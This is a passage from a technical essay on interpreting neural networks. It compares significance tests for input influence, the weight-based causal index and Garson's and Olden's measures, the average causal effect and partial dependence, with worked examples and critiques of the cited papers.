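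On real data the methods disagreed more sharply. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict house values in Californian neighbourhoods from the 1990 census. In the alpha-curves, longitude and latitude had the highest average sensitivities, and latitude had the highest peak. SHAP, which took too much computation to run on more than 1,000 neighbourhoods, ranked the number of bedrooms first and gave location little weight. Permutation gave location a negative importance, meaning that shuffling it improved the predictions. Pizarroso and colleagues favour the alpha-curves because a map shows that prices vary with location. But the map is evidence about the housing market, and a network can fail to use an input that affects prices.

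In their diabetes example, with 442 patients, body mass index ranked first at every α. Blood pressure rose from fifth on average sensitivity to second on peak sensitivity, so it may matter much more for some patients than for most.

### Testing whether an input has no influence

A trained network almost never gives an irrelevant input a slope of exactly zero, because training also fits some of the noise in the data. The 0.030 for X3 in the NeuralSens example is a case of this. A significance test checks whether a slope is larger than noise would explain.

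Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, assume that the outcome is Y = f0(X) + noise for an unknown function f0. Their null hypothesis is that the average of (∂f0/∂xj)² over the inputs is zero, which means that input j does not affect f0 anywhere. The test statistic is the same average for the fitted network, which is the square of its root mean square sensitivity. The hypothesis is about f0 rather than the fitted network, whose slopes can be computed without a test. For example, if repayment followed the test function plus noise, the hypothesis would be true for schooling.

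To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, they prove that for large samples the gap between the fitted network and f0 behaves like a random function. An irrelevant input then has only the slope of that gap. In practice they approximate the threshold as follows:

1. Create 500 networks with random weights.
2. Give each one a random score, drawn from a normal distribution whose variance is the network's average squared output, and pick the network with the highest score.
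3. Compute the mean squared derivative of the chosen network.
4. Repeat the scoring 10,000 times and take the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

The input is significant at the 5% level if its statistic, rescaled for the sample size, is above this threshold. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer of units with S-shaped activation functions and requires the number of units to grow with the sample size.

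Horel and Giesecke simulated 100,000 cases of Y = 8 + X1² + X2·X3 + cos(X4) + exp(X5·X6) + 0.1·X7 plus noise, with an irrelevant X8 and all inputs uniform between −1 and 1. The statistic was 1.31 for X1 (exact value 4/3), 0.0101 for X7 (exact value 0.01) and 0.0000042 for X8. Over 250 simulated datasets, the test always detected the seven relevant inputs, whereas a t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only X7.

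The false positive rates are less reassuring. The procedure above never declared X8 significant, but another way of approximating the same threshold did so in 35% of datasets, when the rate should be 5%. In a version of the simulation with correlated inputs, the rate was 0.4%, but X8 was not one of the correlated inputs. The simulation therefore did not test the harder case of an irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one, as schooling is with job grade.

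Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, tested this case with a different procedure. They shuffle the values of one input, retrain the network and record its mean squared derivative, and repeat this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled runs with a larger statistic than the original. When the inputs were independent, an irrelevant input was significant in 5% of simulations, which is the intended rate. This rose to 9% when the inputs had an average correlation of 0.13 and to 32% when it was 0.60. Shuffling schooling would also destroy its link with job grade. The retrained networks could then separate the effects of the two inputs more easily than the original could, so the test would underestimate how large the original network's slopes can be by chance.

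Mandel and Barnett also supply a test of whether a slope varies enough to count as nonlinear, a question NeuralSens left open. They build artificial outcomes in which the input has a strictly linear effect, retrain the network on those, and compare how much the slopes vary in the retrained and original networks. In simulations, the test flagged a linear effect as nonlinear 5% of the time, a quadratic effect every time, and a sine wave 86% of the time. Headache and dizziness were significant predictors of a total symptom score in data on 544 teenagers examined for concussion. The test found no evidence of nonlinearity there, which is correct because the total is a sum that includes both symptoms.

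With a large dataset, nearly every input can be significant. Horel and Giesecke applied their test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, and found 64 of 68 inputs significant. The largest test statistic was 1.64, for the previous sale price, and the tenth largest was only 0.057, for the floor area. By contrast, Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2020), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deeper networks with smooth units and found that only a few of about 800 candidate predictors of the extra return that investors earn on shares were significant. No macroeconomic predictor was significant at the 1% level. Fallahgoul (2025), in *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests*, develops the theory further to bring it closer to current deep-learning practice.

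Two of the test's inventors have since moved away from derivatives. In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025) replace an input with a reference value, such as its mean, and measure how much the prediction error increases for each case in a test set. The input counts as significant if the median increase is significantly above zero. The p-values are exact for any sample size, and the method needs no retraining. Unlike the earlier test, it checks whether the input helps this network to predict in the typical case. Input B from the alpha-curve example would fail, because replacing it changes nothing for 99 people in 100, so the median increase is zero.

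### A 2025 application to diabetes and images

Miao and Matveev checked a sensitivity ranking by retraining. Their network predicted diabetes from eight clinical measurements, using ten hidden units and 500 training cases, and was right for 82.5% of 200 test cases. They used Sobol indices instead of averaging derivatives. These indices divide up the variance of the output and are mathematically linked to squared derivatives. With 65,536 sample points, glucose, body mass index and age ranked highest.

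A new network trained on these three and insulin reached about 80%, while one trained on the other four inputs reached about 69%. The first network classified roughly five fewer patients in 200 correctly than the original, which used all eight inputs, and that difference is too small to separate from chance. The ranking was clearly useful for choosing inputs. But retraining measures how well each set of inputs can predict the outcome, not how the original network used them, and a new network may use them differently.

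Sobol indices would have taken too many runs for images with 3,072 input values, so Miao and Matveev slightly raised one pixel value at a time and recorded the change in the size (Euclidean norm) of each layer block's output. In VGG-16, an image network with five blocks, the sensitivities fell from around 1 in the first block to around 0.01 in the fifth. In ResNet-18, which has shortcuts that carry signals past layers, they were still around 1 in the last group of layers.

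Miao and Matveev suggest that adding deeper layers to a network like VGG-16 may therefore be ineffective. The measure is too coarse to support this, because the sensitivity would be zero even if a block's output changed completely, as long as its overall size stayed the same. The two networks were also about equally accurate on new images (84.9% for VGG-16 and 83.0% for ResNet-18).

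## The causal index: adding up products of weights

A sensitivity belongs to one data point, and summaries of sensitivities need a dataset. The causal index needs only the network's weights. To compute it, one multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. In a network with one hidden layer, input i has one path through each hidden unit j, with weight wji into the unit and weight vj out of it, so the index is

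Ci = Σj vj·wji

For f = 3·relu(x1 + 2·x2) + 5·relu(x1 − 3·x2), the causal index is 3·1 + 5·1 = 8 for x1 and 3·2 + 5·(−3) = −9 for x2. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each has 10³⁰ paths from each input to the output, but multiplying the layers' weight matrices together gives the same sums without listing the paths.

### Rules from a waterworks

The name comes from engineers at Hitachi, who described the index in a patent application with a Japanese priority date of March 1989 and presented it at a conference in 1990. A European version of the application, *Supporting method and system for process operation* (Baba, Enbutsu and colleagues, 1996), uses a waterworks as its main example.

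A waterworks adds a flocculant to raw water to make fine dirt clump together and settle. Operators adjust the dose partly from their memory of similar days, and the engineers wanted a network to learn to do this from the plant's records. Their simplest network had five inputs (temperature, turbidity, alkalinity, pH and flow rate), three hidden units and one output, the dose. They trained it on ten days from one year, all days when the treatment had worked. On the other 355 days, its doses differed from the real ones by about 20% on average.

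Adding the readings from five hours earlier reduced the error to 17%, and adding the changes between the two sets of readings reduced it to 12%. Using separate networks for fine and rainy weather reduced it to 7%. An ordinary regression on the whole year's data had an error of about 14%. These errors measure how well the networks imitated the operators, but they don't test the index.

The index had a different purpose, which was to turn the trained weights into rules that an operator could read. Baba and colleagues call it a "causality index" and use it as follows:

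1. Compute the index for an input and an output, and compare it with a threshold.
2. If it is above the threshold, ask an operator whether the relationship is causal. If the operator agrees, store it as a rule, for example that the dose increases with turbidity. Otherwise, store it as a candidate.
3. If it is below the threshold, store the relationship as a candidate without asking, or discard it.
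4. If a candidate relationship keeps occurring in the plant, ask the operator again.

In this procedure the operator decides what counts as causal, and the index is only used to choose which questions to ask. Baba and colleagues also allow an automatic version that stores every relationship above the threshold as knowledge without asking the operator.

There is some doubt about the formula because the abstract and the description differ. The formula in the abstract adds up the products with their signs. The one in the description adds up their absolute values and takes the direction of the rule from the sign of the product. This works with one hidden unit but not with several, because the products can have different signs and the rule doesn't specify which one gives the direction. Suppose turbidity's weights into three hidden units are 2, −1 and 0.5, and the weights from those units to the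 dose are 1.5, 0.5 and −2. The products are 3, −0.5 and −1, so the signed sum is 1.5 and the absolute sum is 4.5. The signed sum gives a single direction, here positive, and later researchers adopted it as the causal index.

The first claim of Hitachi's 1998 US patent, *Supporting method and system for process operation*, drops the word "causal" and describes the same sum of products as a measure of the "relationship" between an input and an output.

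### Other uses of the word in the 1990s

In *Knowledge extraction from artificial neural network models*, Boger and Guterman (1997) adopted the index for inspecting trained networks, along with tools for identifying redundant inputs and hidden units and for analysing how hidden units behave in classification. They demonstrated the tools on a standard problem, recognising digits on a faulty seven-segment display, and pointed to applications in large models of industrial processes.

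Other researchers used the word "causal" for a different calculation. In *Semantic extraction using neural network modelling and sensitivity analysis*, Goh (1993) used "causal inferencing" to mean finding which input has the largest effect on the output, and measured this with a sensitivity index. Goh also applied the index to subsets of the data to see whether the answer changed with the conditions, and tested it on problems such as parity, where the output is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. Subsets matter for parity because the effect of one input depends on the others. With two inputs, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x2 is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x2 is 1. An index computed from weights alone cannot show this because it has a single value for each input.

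Derivatives take extra work to use, which helps to explain the appeal of using the weights alone. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes a study of a nuclear power plant that ranked measurements by their influence on the plant's heat rate. The derivatives depended on the input pattern as well as on the weights, so the researchers had to average them over patterns. The causal index avoids this averaging, but it leaves out how the network responds to actual inputs.

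### Garson's and Olden's measures

Ecologists have used two similar measures. As Pizarroso and colleagues describe them, Garson's method (1991) adds up the absolute values of the products and divides each input's sum by the total for all the inputs, which gives shares between 0 and 1. Olden's method keeps the signs and does not rescale the result. It is therefore the same formula as the causal index under another name. For the network at the start of this section, the measures compare as follows:

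| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal index, or Olden's connection weights | 8 | −9 |
| Sum of absolute products | 8 | 21 |
| Garson's share | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Partial derivative at (1, 1) | 3 | 6 |

At the point (1, 1), the output rises with x2 even though x2's causal index is negative. Garson's share has no sign, so it can't indicate a direction.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested such measures on data simulated from numerical relationships they had chosen, so they could compare each method's ranking of the inputs with the correct one. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used a real ecological dataset, in which nobody knew the true importance of each variable. In the simulated data, the average similarity to the correct ranking was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other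 methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The other methods identified the few most important inputs or none. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most, did worst.

A likely reason is that trained networks contain paths that cancel. If a network computes 5·tanh(x) − 5·tanh(x), the input has no effect. The signed sum is correctly 0, but the absolute sum is 10. Real networks rarely contain exact copies, but training can leave an unimportant input with large weights whose effects nearly cancel.

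However, cancelling is correct only if the two units respond at the same values of the input. If one unit responds to high values and the other to low values, the input matters at both ends, but the signed sum can still be zero. The weights into and out of a unit are not enough to determine which case applies, because that also depends on the bias, the nonlinear function and the data. The simulation therefore supports using connection weights for relationships like those Olden and colleagues generated, but not for inputs whose effect changes direction.

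### What the sum computes

Removing every nonlinear function from a network would leave a linear model with the causal indices as its coefficients. In the original network, the chain rule gives the partial derivative by multiplying each path's product of weights by the slope σ′(zj) of its hidden unit, then adding up the results. The causal index equals the partial derivative wherever all these slopes are 1.

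The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, has a slope of 1 at zero and a smaller slope everywhere else. Suppose all hidden units use tanh, all biases are zero and the output is a plain weighted sum. When every input is zero, every hidden unit receives zero, so every slope is 1 and the causal index equals the derivative at the origin. This also holds with several hidden layers, because each layer outputs only zeros.

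Biases can make the causal index differ from the slope at the origin. The network tanh(x + 2) has a causal index of 1, but its slope at the origin is only 0.07. Even without biases, the slope at the origin may be a poor guide to the network's behavior at other points. The network tanh(2x) − 2·tanh(x) has an index of 2 − 2 = 0, which matches its slope at x = 0, but its output falls from 0 to −0.56 as x rises to 1.

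Whether the origin is a sensible place to measure a slope depends on how the analyst scaled the inputs. If they are in standard deviations from the mean, the origin is the average case. Baba and colleagues recommend scaling the readings to lie between 0 and 1. Their units follow a different S-shaped curve, with a slope of 1/4 at zero, and their equations contain no biases. The signed index is therefore proportional to the derivative at the all-zero input, with the same factor for every input variable. But if 0 stands for the lowest reading, the all-zero input describes water with the year's lowest temperature, turbidity, alkalinity, pH and flow all at once, which the plant may never have treated.

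For relu networks with one hidden layer, the causal index also equals the slope far out in one direction plus the slope far out in the opposite direction, provided every hidden unit's weighted sum changes along the way. This is because each unit is then on at exactly one of the two ends. In the example network, the slopes are (3, 6) far out towards high values of both inputs and (5, −15) far out towards low values of both, which add up to (8, −9). Both ends may lie well outside the data.

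### Two networks for the absolute value

A small network can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x). The first unit is active only when x is positive, and the second only when x is negative. The products of the weights along the two paths are 1·1 and 1·(−1), so the causal index, their sum, is 0, even though the output depends only on x.

Another network computes 2·relu(x) − relu(x + 1) + 1. Between −1 and 0, the first relu is off and the output is −(x + 1) + 1 = −x. Between 0 and 1, both are on and the output is 2x − (x + 1) + 1 = x. The output is again |x| between −1 and 1, but the causal index is now 2·1 − 1·1 = 1.

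The two networks give different outputs only when x is below −1, where relu(x) + relu(−x) keeps rising as x decreases and the other network stays at 1. Each network's score is the sum of its slopes at the two ends. For relu(x) + relu(−x), the slopes are −1 and 1, so the score is 0. For the other network they are 0 and 1, so the score is 1. If all the data lie between −1 and 1, the scores differ even though the networks make the same prediction for every data point.

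Adding units that stay off between −1 and 1 can produce any other score. For example, adding −7·relu(−x − 1) to either network raises the causal index by 7 without changing any output in that range. Summing the absolute values of the products avoids the score of zero, but the result still depends on how the network is built, since the two networks have sums of 2 and 3. By contrast, the root mean square sensitivity is 1 for both networks on any data between −1 and 1 that excludes zero, where the function has a corner.

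The example is less artificial than it looks. Parity with two inputs equals |x1 − x2|, and changing either input from 0 to 1 or back always changes the answer. The network relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1) computes parity, but both inputs get a causal index of 0. The network relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1) gives the same answers for all four combinations of 0 and 1, but both inputs get a causal index of −1.

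The test function f = x1·x2 + x3 shows the same problem for networks that agree on every possible input. A formula has no weights, so it needs a network first. Hidden units that square their weighted sums can compute it exactly:

f = ¼·[(x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)² + (x3 + 1)² − (x3 − 1)²]

Squaring removes the sign, so replacing (x1 − x2)² with (x2 − x1)² and (x3 − 1)² with (1 − x3)² leaves the function unchanged everywhere. The causal indices do change:

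| Squared terms with a minus sign | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x1 − x2)² and (x3 − 1)² | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (x2 − x1)² and (1 − x3)² | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Few networks use squares, but the example shows that the causal index violates implementation invariance, one of the axioms behind Integrated Gradients. x1 and x2 are interchangeable in the product, but an arbitrary choice of signs determines which of them scores zero. Only x4 has the same score in both rows, because no weight leads out of it.

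### In what sense the index is causal

The word "causal" has some justification inside the network. An input can affect the output only along these paths, and the weights are part of the program that computes the output. If every path from an input contains a zero weight, changing that input cannot change the output, however strongly it correlates with the other inputs. Schooling (x4) has an index of zero for this reason, even though it helps to predict the score. The sum of absolute products is zero only in this case, so a zero there proves that the input has no influence. A signed sum can also be zero because positive and negative products cancel, as in relu(x) + relu(−x), which still depends on x.

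But the index does not compute the effect of any intervention, which would require setting the input to a chosen value and running the network, including its nonlinear functions. In both networks for |x|, changing x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, whatever their causal indices are.

The causal index also differs from a correlation, which depends on the data. If all the data lie between 0 and 1, the correlation between x and |x| is 1, but the causal index of a network that computes |x| can still be 0. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a review of ways to turn networks into readable rules, nevertheless interprets the index's sign as a positive or negative correlation between input and output.

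Claims about the plant would need much more evidence. The waterworks network learned to reproduce the operators' doses, so a large index for turbidity could at best describe how the network imitates their decisions. It would not show that a higher dose clears the water, or even that the operators were responding to turbidity. They might have increased the dose whenever it rained, and rain also makes a river cloudy.

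The index also does not show which variable is the cause. Baba and colleagues assign the causes to the input layer before training starts. If a network were instead trained to predict the turbidity of the incoming water from the dose, the index would probably be positive, because operators add more flocculant to dirtier water. Interpreting that index causally would lead to the false conclusion that flocculant makes the river cloudy. The display problem that Boger and Guterman used has the same reversal. The network predicts the digit from the lit segments, but in the display the digit determines which segments light up.

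## The average causal effect: definition and calculation

To find the average causal effect (ACE), an analyst sets one input to a chosen value, runs the network with the other inputs varying as usual, and averages the outputs. The causal index, by contrast, is calculated without running the network. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the ACE from a causal model of the network, and their derivation shows which assumptions it needs.

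### The network as a causal model

As a structural causal model, the two-unit network from the earlier sections is this short program:

1. X1 and X2 get their values from outside the network.
2. H1 := relu(X1 + 2·X2)
3. H2 := relu(X1 − 3·X2)
4. Y := 3·H1 + 5·H2

Substituting lines 2 and 3 into line 4 removes the hidden units and leaves Y := 3·relu(X1 + 2·X2) + 5·relu(X1 − 3·X2). In a deeper network, one repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. The shorter model gives the same output for every setting of the inputs, but it can no longer be used to find the effect of setting a hidden unit.

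Line 1 requires Chattopadhyay and colleagues' assumption that inputs may share hidden causes but do not cause one another. The lighting in a photograph, for example, affects many pixels at once.

Under this assumption, setting one input leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. An intervention can only affect variables downstream of it, and only hidden units and the output are downstream of an input. The lighting still links the other pixels to each other, but it no longer determines the pixel that was set.

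The test function f = x1·x2 + x3 violates this assumption, so the ACE of schooling (x4) will omit the effect schooling has through job grade (x3).

### The effect for one data point

Written as a formula, the individual causal effect of setting input i to a value a is

f(x1, …, a, …, xn) − f(x1, …, xi, …, xn)

At u = (2, 0.5, 1, 1) the output of the test function is 2. Setting x1 to 3 gives 3·0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the individual causal effect is 0.5. Setting x2 to 3 has an effect of 5, setting x3 to 3 has an effect of 2, and changing x4 has no effect. For a person with x2 = −0.5, raising x1 from 2 to 3 would lower the output by 0.5.

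In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) plot a curve for each data point, showing how the output changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. The individual causal effect is the difference in height between two points on the curve. They call the curve an "individual conditional expectation", which is also abbreviated ICE. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) calls the difference a forward marginal effect when the input rises by a fixed step.

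Chattopadhyay and colleagues claim that the other inputs bias such scores, and they illustrate this with the product *a*·*b* and a baseline of (2, 2). Integrated Gradients gives *a* a score of about 3.5 at the point (3, 5) and about 51 at (3, 100), even though *a* increases from 2 to 3 in both cases.

I don't think this is a bias, because the effect of a depends on b. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b = 5 and 100 when b = 100. Averaging over b gives a single answer for everyone with a = 3, but that answer describes the network's behaviour across a population and may not be correct for any individual in it.

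### The average effect

Since the other inputs keep their ordinary joint distribution, the interventional expectation E[y | do(xi = a)] is an average over that distribution. For an input with only two values, the usual average causal effect is E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]. Most network inputs have many possible values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the ACE for each value a:

ACE(xi = a) = E[y | do(xi = a)] − baseline for xi

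The baseline is the average of the interventional expectations over values of a drawn uniformly from the input's range [low, high]. A positive ACE therefore means that setting the input to a gives a higher average output than the average across that range, but it doesn't mean that raising the input further would raise the output.

For the test function with settings between −3 and 3, the calculation needs only the fact that every input has mean 0 and that X1 and X2 are independent:

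| Input set to a | Average output | Baseline | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | a·E[X2] + E[X3] = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | a·E[X1] + E[X3] = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | E[X1·X2] + a = a | 0 | a |
| x4 | E[X1·X2] + E[X3] = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ACE is (0, 0, a, 0). The ACE of x4 is zero because the network does not use schooling. The ACEs of x1 and x2 are zero because of the same cancellation that makes their mean sensitivities zero. If X2 had mean 3, the ACE of x1 would be 3a.

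At u, the ACEs of the four actual values are (0, 0, 1, 0). They add up to 1, but the output is 2. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they do not aim to divide the output among the inputs. The ACE depends only on the function and the input distribution, so it satisfies implementation invariance, unlike the causal index. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also say that the ACE satisfies the sensitivity axiom, but the ACE of x1 is zero even though changing x1 from 0 to 1 changes the output when x2 = 1.

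*Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) uses "average causal effect" for a different quantity, based on how much an intervention changes the network's output probabilities.

### The same curve as partial dependence

Statisticians had been drawing the interventional expectation for years under another name. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, wanted to show how a complicated prediction model depends on one or two of its inputs. The proposed partial dependence function fixes the chosen input at a and averages the model's output over the ordinary distribution of the rest:

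PD(a) = E[f(a, Xrest)] ≈ (1/N)·[f(a, rest of case 1) + … + f(a, rest of case N)]

If setting xi leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, the partial dependence of y on xi at the value a equals E[y | do(xi = a)]. The ACE is then the partial dependence curve shifted up or down by a constant. Friedman recommended this curve for any black-box model, including neural networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not cite Friedman's paper, but they add the causal derivation, a particular baseline, faster ways to calculate the curve and an extension to recurrent networks.

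Zhao and Hastie (2019) point out in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* that the formula also matches Pearl's adjustment for confounders, which gave the risk of 1/6 in the exercise example. For an outcome in the world, that adjustment is valid only if the other inputs account for all the confounding and none of them is an effect of the input being set. Confounding is not a problem for the network's own output because, as Zhao (2024) explains in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, the output is a known function of the inputs, so no unmeasured variable can influence it by another route. The second condition still applies, because partial dependence shows only the direct effect when inputs cause one another, as Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023) prove in *Causal Dependence Plots*.

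The two curves are the same, so results about partial dependence also apply to the ACE. Friedman showed that if a model is the sum of a function of xi and a function of the remaining inputs, the curve equals the first function plus a constant. This is why the ACE of x3 in the test function is exactly a. If the model is instead the product of two such functions, the curve equals the first function times a constant. For x1·x2, that constant is the average of X2, which is zero, so the curve is flat.

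Goldstein and colleagues show the same cancellation in a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rises with X2 at a slope of 5 if X3 is positive and falls at the same rate if X3 is negative. The partial dependence curve for X2 was nearly flat, but the individual curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling. In data on Boston house prices, the curve for home age was also largely flat. The individual curves showed that predicted prices tended to rise with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median and to fall elsewhere. An analyst who has computed the average from the data can draw the individual curves behind it without running the model again, so there is little reason to leave them out.

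Correlated inputs cause another problem. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, give an example with 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1, with both inputs between about 0 and 1. Calculating the partial dependence at x1 = 0.3 requires running the model with x2 values from across that range, although in the data x2 is always close to 0.3 when x1 is. The average then includes outputs for input combinations that training never constrained. The network does compute these outputs, but they may have little to do with its behaviour in use. The hidden common causes that Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow can produce this kind of correlation.

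Apley and Zhu's alternative, accumulated local effects, averages the slope among cases that actually have values near x1, then adds up these averages along the range. For the test function it gives the same curves as the ACE, because everywhere the slope is 1 for x3 and 0 for x4.

### The slope of the curve

The ACE has a simple link to the partial derivative. If a rises slightly, the average output changes by the average of the individual changes, so

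slope of the ACE at a = E[∂f/∂xi (a, Xrest)]

*Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) proves this and the corresponding result for higher derivatives. The baseline is a constant, so its derivative is zero.

This average sets xi to a for every data point, whereas the mean sensitivity in NeuralSens uses each data point's own value of xi. For the function x1² with a standard normal input, the mean sensitivity is zero because the negative and positive slopes cancel, but the ACE has slope 2a and so shows the full U-shape. Neither average detects the product x1·x2.

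Kancheti and colleagues use the link to train networks whose effects have a shape chosen by an expert, such as always rising or always zero. Their training objective penalizes differences between the network's derivatives and the derivative of the chosen shape. Because they work with derivatives, they don't need to choose a baseline. In one experiment, a network predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the chosen effect of race was zero. For the African American category, the typical distance of the ACE curve from the chosen one fell from 0.055 to 0.016, while test accuracy fell from 67.90% to 67.09%.

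The penalty applies at each data point separately, so it is stricter than requiring a flat ACE. A network could have a flat ACE for race and still favour a group in some cases and disadvantage it in others, because these effects can cancel in the average, as they do for x1 in the test function. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) constrains the averaged curve, so it would presumably allow this.

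### Choosing a baseline for the average

Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose the uniform average as the baseline because, without other information, they assume that whoever intervenes is equally likely to pick any value in the range. It also sensibly gives a flat curve an ACE of zero everywhere. If the analyst knows which interventions are likely, their distribution can replace the uniform one. The baseline can also be a single meaningful reference value, which they say would ideally be a point where the network's output favors no class over another.

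Users of partial dependence have chosen other baselines. *Function Trees* (2024) shifts each curve so that its average over the data is zero, as Friedman did in some plots. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) subtracts the curve's value at the centre or mean of the inputs. Goldstein and colleagues found that individual curves are easiest to read when they all start from zero at the lowest or highest observed value.

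Suppose the interventional expectation is a², the input is standard normal and the settings run from −3 to 3. The four choices give:

| Baseline | Its value | ACE at a = 0 | ACE at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over uniform settings | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Average over the data | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Value at the mean | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Value at the lowest setting | 9 | −9 | −5 |

The sign of the ACE at a = 2 depends on the baseline, but the difference in ACE between the two settings is 4 in every row. Comparisons between settings are therefore safer to report than single ACE values.

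The uniform baseline also depends on where the range ends. If an output equals income in thousands and incomes run from 0 to 200, the baseline is 100. If the analyst takes the range from the data, adding one person with an income of 2,000 raises the baseline to 1,000 and makes everyone else's ACE negative.

*Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018), published a year before the ACE was introduced, used the outcome's probability without intervention as the reference. For each value a variable can take, it subtracts this reference from the outcome's probability after setting the variable to that value. The "expected causal effect" is the average of these differences, weighted by how probable each value is given what is known about the case.

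Suppose that half of all images contain a head, and that a network reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9 if there is a head and 0.1 if there is not. If nothing else is linked to both the head and the report, the probability of a report without an intervention is 0.5. Adding a head raises this probability by 0.4, and removing one lowers it by 0.4. For an image known to contain a head, the expected causal effect is 0.4. If nothing is known about the image, the expected causal effect is zero, because the two differences have equal weight and cancel. The ordinary average causal effect of a head is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in both cases.

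Harradon and colleagues applied their measure to features inside image networks. They extracted these features with additional networks trained to compress the internal activity, then switched features off at random and fitted a causal model to the results. In a pedestrian-detection network, a feature that seemed to represent a person's outline had an expected causal effect of 0.097, while one that seemed to represent feet had an effect of less than 0.001.

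### Direct averaging and the Taylor formula

The simplest way to calculate an interventional expectation is to do what the definition describes:

1. Choose a value a for input i.
2. Replace input i with a in every row of the data and leave the other inputs as they are.
3. Run the network on every row and average the outputs.
4. Repeat for other values of a.

With 10,000 rows and 100 settings, this takes a million runs for each input. Friedman noted the same problem and suggested using a sample of the rows. The precision of a direct average depends on the spread of the outputs and the number of rows. For an output between 0 and 1, the standard error with 10,000 independent rows is at most 0.005, however many inputs there are. This contradicts Chattopadhyay and colleagues' other argument, that a direct average would be imprecise because networks have so many inputs.

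Their own method replaces the network with a quadratic approximation around a single point, μ. This point has the value a for input i and the mean value for every other input. A second-order Taylor expansion predicts the output near μ from the output at μ, the slopes there and the second derivatives, which measure how the slopes change. When one averages the expansion over the data, the slope terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero. What remains is

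E[y | do(xi = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½·Tr(Hessian·Covariance)

The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives at μ. The covariance matrix shows how much each pair of inputs varies together, with each input's variance on the diagonal. Its row and column for input i contain only zeros, because a fixed input does not vary. All the other means and covariances come directly from the data, since the intervention does not change them. The trace, Tr, sums the diagonal of the product of the two matrices, which is the same as multiplying each second derivative by the matching covariance and adding the results.

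Suppose f = x1·x2², where X2 is standard normal, and we set x1 to a. Then μ = (a, 0) and f(μ) = 0. The second derivative with respect to x2 is 2·x1 = 2a, and the variance of X2 is 1. The other terms are zero, so the formula gives 0 + ½·2a·1 = a. This matches the exact answer, a·E[X2²] = a. Running the network with x2 at its mean would give 0 for every a.

The formula is exact whenever the function is at most quadratic in the inputs that still vary, as the test function is. For x1·x2⁴, which is quartic in x2, it gives 0 instead of the true average, 3a. The formula also assumes smooth activation functions. A relu network's second derivatives are zero everywhere except at its corners, so the correction is usually zero and the formula returns f(μ). For x1·relu(x2 − 1), it gives 0 for every a, but the true average is about 0.08a.

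### A shortcut for large networks

Computing the full Hessian takes about as many backward passes as there are inputs, and the analyst must repeat this for each setting. With 20 inputs and 100 settings, that is about 2,000 passes per input. This is far fewer than a million, but images have many more inputs and so need many more passes.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues avoid the Hessian by splitting the covariance matrix into directions v1, v2, …, along which the data vary without correlation. Each direction's length is the standard deviation of the data along it. The trace equals the sum of the function's second derivatives along these directions, and each of those needs only three outputs:

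[f(μ + ε·v) + f(μ − ε·v) − 2·f(μ)] / ε²

For x1·x2², the inputs vary only along v = (0, 1). The three outputs are a·ε², a·ε² and 0, so the expression equals 2a, and half of that is again a.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, one computation for a network with four hidden layers took 0.04 seconds with the shortcut and 3.04 seconds with the full Hessian, and the two results agreed almost perfectly. The directions also stay the same for every value of a, so the analyst has to find them only once per input. The step ε was 10⁻⁶, and dividing by its square magnifies rounding errors by a factor of 10¹², so a program that uses the usual single precision would need a larger step.

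The shortcut reduces the computation needed for the correction but doesn't fix errors in the quadratic approximation itself, so I would still check a few settings by direct averaging.

### Fitting a polynomial

Chattopadhyay and colleagues calculate the interventional expectation at evenly spaced settings, then fit a polynomial in a to the results, which they call a causal regressor. They choose its degree with a Bayesian procedure that balances closeness of fit against complexity. To get the baseline, they integrate the polynomial over the range and divide by the range's length. Finding the ACE at any new value then takes one evaluation of the polynomial and one subtraction.

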